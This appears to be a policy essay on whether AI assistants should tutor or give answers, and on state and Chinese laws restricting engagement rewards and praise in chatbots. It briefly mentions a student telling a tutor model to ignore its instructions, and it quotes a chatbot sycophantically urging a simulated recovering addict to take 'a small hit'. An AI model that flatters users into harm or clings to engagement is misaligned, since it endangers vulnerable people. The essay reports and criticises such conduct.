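Many users don't want a lesson. A tourist who asks for a menu translation wants to order lunch, and a manager who needs one spreadsheet formula may never need another. An assistant that answers them with hints wastes their time and patronizes them. It also can't always distinguish these users from Ruth, because a question about completing the square could come from a student, her father or an engineer.

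The objection is strong against making every assistant a tutor, but weaker against helping people who have said they want to learn. Ruth might choose on Sunday to have hints all week, then want full answers when she is tired on Tuesday. Keeping to her earlier choice respects what she wanted when she thought about it, much as the host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example respects a guest by moving the crisps. Schools also have some right to choose for their pupils, since they set the homework to teach them.

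OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should not flatter users or optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way "that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging". The test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the constitution treats the request differently if they have said they want to improve.

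The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, which concerns relationships more than skill. But the Model Spec has also long included an example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it not to give away solutions. When the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the correct response is to keep working through it with her. A school that builds a tutor on OpenAI's model can therefore expect it to resist a student who wants the answer, whereas a student who uses ordinary ChatGPT decides for herself whether it gives her the answer.

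Anthropic's document addresses lost skill more directly, but it relies on the model's prediction of what a person would endorse, usually based on a few lines of text. Neither document shows how the models behave in practice. The companies could test this by giving their assistants the same problem from users who say they are studying and users who say they just need the result, then counting how often each group gets a full solution.

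### Study modes, hints and reminders

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks questions, gives hints and checks understanding. OpenAI built it by giving the model instructions rather than training a separate model, so it was quick to release and easy to change. Anthropic and Google offer similar modes for Claude and Gemini.

Trials of specially designed tutors give some reason to expect these modes to help. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard undergraduates learned more physics in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to go one step at a time. But the tests came straight after the lessons, and the students had no access to a version that would simply give them the answers. Bastani and colleagues' trial supports a more cautious expectation, because their guarded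 tutor prevented harm but did not improve what students could do alone.

Students can turn off ChatGPT's study mode in the middle of a conversation, and at launch parents and schools had no way to lock it on. The number of students who switch it off matters as much as how well it teaches, but there seem to be no public figures on this. People in the logic-puzzle experiment asked for help more often when it was easier to get, so a full answer one click away will probably tempt many students who set out to learn.

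Asking for an attempt first is a milder restriction. In 2023 Harsh Kumar and colleagues had about 1,200 people practise mathematics problems online. People who read a language model's explanations did better later than those who saw only the correct answers, and they benefited most if they had tried the problem before reading the explanation. Those who read the explanation first still gained, so an assistant needn't refuse to help students who haven't made an attempt. A product could show the full solution as soon as the student enters an attempt, though she could type anything to get past this.

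Break reminders are common too, and OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Evidence from gambling suggests they have a small effect. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive plays on an online slot machine. After the site introduced the message, about nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were still only about 1% of those who reached it.

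A pause before starting may work better. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 people who used one sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before opening a distracting app and then asks whether they still want to. They backed out 36% of the time, and after six weeks they were trying to open the distracting apps 37% less often than in the first week. These people had chosen to install one sec, so the pause might do less for people who hadn't chosen it.

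For homework, a pause would have to come before the full solution. Ruth would never see a reminder that appears after a long session, because she used only two messages to copy her worksheet.

### California's missing reward clause

California came close to regulating reward schedules in chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyses Senate Bill 243 as it stood that March. That version would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Psychologists call these variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The clause also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", and it protected adults as well as children.

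The committee described the clause as a response to the addictive nature of these chatbots, but noted that it raised free-speech questions. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause, arguing that other digital products had long used variable rewards in ways that harmed mental health. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill.

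The clause was still in the bill on 8 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). To illustrate the danger of sycophancy, the committee quoted a reply from Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, in which a chatbot told Pedro, a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take "a small hit". The committee blamed training that prioritises pleasant short-term interactions, but the bill regulated only the finished chatbot.

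The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has no clause on unpredictable rewards or increased engagement, and it omits the independent audits included in earlier versions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The popular claim that California bans variable rewards in chatbots is probably based on an early version of the bill.

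### What other states ban

Several states passed laws in 2026 that cover rewards or engagement, but only for minors. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) bars operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with intent to increase engagement. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* have almost identical clauses.

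An early version of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 540* (2026) also had this clause, but legislators replaced it. The final version, *Senate Bill 540* (2026), covers any "variable or unpredictable rewards intended to increase engagement" and lists excessive praise separately. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers both rewards and "affirmations". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) doesn't mention reward schedules, but includes excessive praise in a list of manipulative techniques.

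| State | Practice the law targets | Does it name praise? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa | Points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals, given to increase engagement | No | 1 July 2027 |
| Georgia | Variable or unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement; praise designed to deepen attachment or prolong use | Yes | 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | A system of rewards or affirmations, on a variable schedule "or otherwise", meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time | Yes, as "affirmations" | 1 January 2027 |
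| Washington | Techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship, including excessive praise and discouraging breaks | Yes | 1 January 2027 |

A similar bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), repeats the clause on points for minors and would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa introduced the bill on 16 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. If it passes, the rules would take effect a year later.

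### Do these bans reach praise or uneven answers?

No court has yet interpreted the state clauses, since none takes effect before 2027. But courts often read a general phrase after a specific example as meaning things of the same kind, so "points or similar rewards" probably covers coins, badges and virtual gifts. It probably doesn't cover praise, which psychologists count as a reward but which isn't much like points. The laws in Georgia, Oregon and Washington support this reading, because legislators there named praise or affirmations when they wanted to include them.

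Uneven answer quality fits the clause even less well. An assistant that solves one problem and fails the next does reward its user unpredictably, but its developer would rather it solved both and doesn't intend the failures to increase engagement. Georgia's wording is wider but also requires intent, so it would probably cover uneven answers only if a company withheld good answers to keep people prompting.

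The table applies the Idaho and Oregon wording to some invented practices, and the results depend heavily on a few words. It assumes that the user is a minor, that the operator knows this, and that the law covers this kind of product.

| Practice | Idaho's clause | Oregon's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Random bonus coins to keep her chatting | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Ten coins for every message, for the same purpose | Probably allowed, because it is predictable | Probably banned |
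| Warm praise for every draft, designed to prolong use | Probably allowed | Probably banned if it amounts to a "system" |
| Good answers mixed with accidental mistakes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Full solutions to every worksheet | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row is odd in behavioural terms. Idaho's clause depends on a difference between irregular and regular rewards, but nobody has shown that irregular rewards keep people using a chatbot more than regular ones with the same average. Oregon's "or otherwise" avoids relying on that difference, and its clause depends instead on the purpose of the rewards.

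Broader wording can also be harder to apply. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to vague definitions in Washington's bill and asked for objective requirements based on concrete product features. "Excessive praise" is clearly open to this criticism, since parents disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery. But a regulator could test for it by submitting good and weak essays to a chatbot and comparing how often it praises each. Nearly equal rates would suggest that the praise is excessive. Proving that the praise was designed to prolong use would take further evidence.

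### Which assistants do the laws cover?

The laws also cover different products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), California and Washington define companion chatbots by what a system can do, while Oregon defines them by how a system behaves. Oregon's law applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue, so it might not cover a general assistant that only responds to homework questions. Iowa's law covers services whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation, which could include a general chatbot.

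Products that do schoolwork can fall under several legal exemptions. An app that only does algebra homework would probably be exempt from the Iowa and Nebraska laws because it covers one narrow topic, and from Oregon's because it is solely for education. Idaho exempts chatbots used only for productivity. These exemptions make sense in laws about emotional dependence, since few children become attached to an equation solver, but a child who uses one can still miss out on practice.

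The required reminders have the same gap. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes reminders every three hours in most states and every hour for minors in some. Most of them only tell users they are talking to AI. California and Oregon also require a suggestion that minors take a break, but someone who pastes in a worksheet and leaves after two minutes will never see it.

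China's national rules also focus on relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July. According to Just Security, the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt customer service and question-and-answer tools. An ordinary homework helper would probably fall outside them.

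Article 19 of the Chinese rules requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This requirement directly addresses the clinging replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the problems behind the rules. The state laws in Oregon, Georgia and Washington target chatbots that simulate distress when a minor tries to leave.

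### What would a law about learning require?

Legislators could build on tools that some of these laws already require. Nebraska and Iowa make operators offer settings for minors' accounts, and Georgia requires tools for limiting "engagement features". A law could also require a study mode that a parent or school can lock. This would leave adults free to ask for answers, although a determined student could open another account or switch to a different assistant.

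The penalties differ widely in how strongly they deter violations. Iowa and Nebraska cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, which a large company could easily afford. Georgia allows up to $10,000 for each knowing violation and counts each affected user on each day as a separate violation. Using a banned technique on 100 children for 30 days would amount to 3,000 violations, with penalties of up to $30 million.

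Intent may be the hardest part to prove because a chatbot's replies don't show whether its developer rewarded return visits, ratings or correct answers. Georgia's law explicitly doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets. A narrower disclosure rule could require companies to state whether they use engagement as a reward signal or to choose between versions, without revealing the weights or the formula. It could also require them to report whether they have tested users' unaided performance and what they found. Regulators would then have some evidence of intent, and schools could choose a tutor partly by how well its students perform without it.
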